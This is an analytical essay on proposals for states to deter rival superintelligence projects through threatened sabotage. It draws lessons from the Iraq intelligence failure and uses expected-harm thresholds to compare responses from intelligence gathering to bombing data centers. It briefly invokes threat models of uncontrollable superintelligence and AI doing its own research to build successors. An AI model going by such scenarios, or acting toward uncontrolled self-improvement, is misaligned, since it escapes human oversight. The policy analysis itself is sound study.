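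The proposal depends on states knowing when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger for a response, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of deterrence, and concludes in *Refining MAIM* that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stability. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the possibility closest to Iraq, in which a state attacks too early because it has misjudged its rival's progress.

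Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do have a red line, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and build their successors. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's proposed treaty, objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time needed at months to years.

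Even with that much time, a foreign agency would have to distinguish a laboratory where AI does 95% of the research from one where it does 100%. METR struggled to measure AI's contribution at Anthropic even with the company's help.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a country knows when its own grid has failed, and the vagueness is about how much damage would provoke a response. With AI, a country might act on a false alarm against a rival that had not done what it feared.

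Hendrycks and Khoja's most persuasive reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. Governments would still spy on each other's laboratories and prepare to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja would rather have them discuss red lines, agree on steps of escalation and build up mutual inspection. The plan would probably reduce the risk of a mistaken attack if governments did all of that, but adopting only the threat would leave them with the danger that Debs and Monteiro describe and without the better information that could reduce it.

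One part of the proposal repeats an error made over Iraq, which was to treat obstruction as confirmation of a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival protects its project against sabotage and ignores demands for openness, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had disarmed, and a peaceful Chinese company would also have good reasons to protect its data centers.

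Hardening AI projects would cause another problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of physical attack would remain, which it calls dangerously unstable. States would then be left with only the option that does the most harm if their judgment is wrong.

### How China differs from Iraq

Iraq could not seriously threaten the United States in return, but an attack on nuclear-armed China could start a war that killed millions of people. If that made a false alarm ten times as harmful and the harm from a miss stayed the same, a 20% threshold for acting would rise to about 71%. Debs and Monteiro's comparison with North Korea suggests that American leaders take this into account.

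The United States could also rely on deterrence if it failed to detect an Iraqi bomb, which made such a failure less dangerous. Before she became Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice wrote that such weapons would be "unusable", because using them would bring "national obliteration". Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a superintelligence could undermine deterrence, in which case waiting until a rival has the system and then threatening retaliation might not work.

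The widest disagreement is over how bad a miss would be. Scher and colleagues believe superintelligence built with present methods would plausibly lead to human extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. On their view, M is almost unlimited and nobody would get a second chance. CNAS is much more doubtful that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. CNAS thinks this could sometimes be unworkable. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart.

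If M, the harm from failing to stop a dangerous program, is nearly infinite, the decision rule becomes the one percent doctrine, and almost any suspicion seems to justify an attack. But a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war, which would also be close to the worst thing that could happen. An official who thinks the two errors would be equally bad should require a probability above 50% that the program is dangerous before striking, however large both harms are.

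Whether to attack also depends on what the United States fears. If the fear is that China will use superintelligence to dominate the United States, destroying the Chinese project removes the danger for a while. But if the fear is that nobody can control a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues worry, an American one would be just as dangerous, and attacking China's laboratories while American ones carried on would make little sense.

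A government may also have less time to decide whether to act against a rival's AI program. In March 2003 the United States could have waited for the inspectors at little risk, because even in the 2002 Estimate, analysts did not expect Iraq to have a nuclear weapon before 2007. Scher and colleagues think automated research could produce AI well beyond human ability within months or a few years.

Waiting can still be the best choice when events move quickly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival has crossed a threshold, and that acting on a false alarm and missing a real threat would each do 100 units of harm. Acting now and never acting then both have an expected harm of 50. If another month of investigation would settle the matter, and there is a 20% chance that a real threat would become unstoppable during that month, the expected harm of waiting is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. Even if that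 chance were 80%, the expected harm would be 40, slightly less than that of acting now. The case for waiting is weaker if the extra month is unlikely to produce new evidence, which may well be true of a secret AI program.

### Responses that a government can take back

A government usually has options between attacking and doing nothing. Responses that cost less make sense even when the threat is less likely to be real, although they also prevent less of the harm. The table uses invented costs for responses to a threat that would do 100 units of harm if nobody responded. Each threshold probability is the cost of the response divided by the harm it would prevent.

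| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the threat is real | Act above | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence and ask the rival for an explanation | 0.5 | 10 | 5% | Yes |
| Cut off advanced chips | 5 | 25 | 20% | Mostly |
| Sabotage the project covertly | 20 | 40 | 50% | No, though the rival can rebuild |
| Bomb the data centers | 60 | 75 | 80% | No |

A response that passes its threshold may not be the best one. At a probability of 60%, sabotage would prevent an expected 24 units of harm while causing 20, for a gain of 4. Cutting off chips would prevent an expected 15 while causing 5, for a gain of 10. A president who asked only whether sabotage was justified would conclude that it was and overlook the better option.

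The United States has chosen milder responses before. After the Korean War took it by surprise in 1950, Air Force chief General Hoyt Vandenberg believed a Soviet attack might be only eight months away, and some officials talked of striking first with nuclear weapons. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, the government built up its forces instead, and the attack never came. The country also responded to the supposed missile gap by building missiles, which was expensive but left time to discover the mistake.

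Milder responses also carry risks. *Watching the Bear* notes that American analysts rarely considered that Soviet weapons programs might partly be reactions to American ones. If they were, the extra American missiles could have encouraged the buildup that the analysts feared. A chip cutoff could likewise persuade Chinese leaders that they were in a race, even if they had not thought so before.

Covert sabotage is less reversible than it looks, because a government that stops the operation can't easily convince the victim that it has stopped. Large computer systems also fail without sabotage, and a laboratory that had been attacked once might blame its rival for the next accident. Both countries could then raise false alarms.

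In 2003 the milder response to Iraq was already in place. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that sanctions, import controls and inspections were containing Iraq, so the choice "was never between war and doing nothing". Supporters of the war could fairly answer that sanctions had been falling apart and that the inspectors were there only because of an army that could not stay forever. But after the invasion David Kay said that in about 300 interviews, Iraqi scientists and officials had often mentioned the effect of sanctions, and that the belief that this effect was fading might need to be reassessed.

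The war also created some of the dangers it was supposed to remove. Looters stripped nuclear sites that held radioactive material, and weapons scientists lost their jobs and might have sold their skills. Carnegie warned that other governments could conclude that only nuclear weapons would protect them from invasion. Some of this harm would have followed even if the intelligence had been right. An attack on a Chinese laboratory could have similar effects. The surviving researchers would still know how to build the system, and would probably work with much more money and secrecy the next time.

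A government can also make a response easier to reverse by deciding in advance when it will end. The sanctions on Iraq were to last until Iraq proved that it had disarmed, which it could not do. A restriction on chips could instead expire after six months unless the agencies produced new evidence, so that a restriction based on a false alarm would not continue just because the rival could not prove its innocence.
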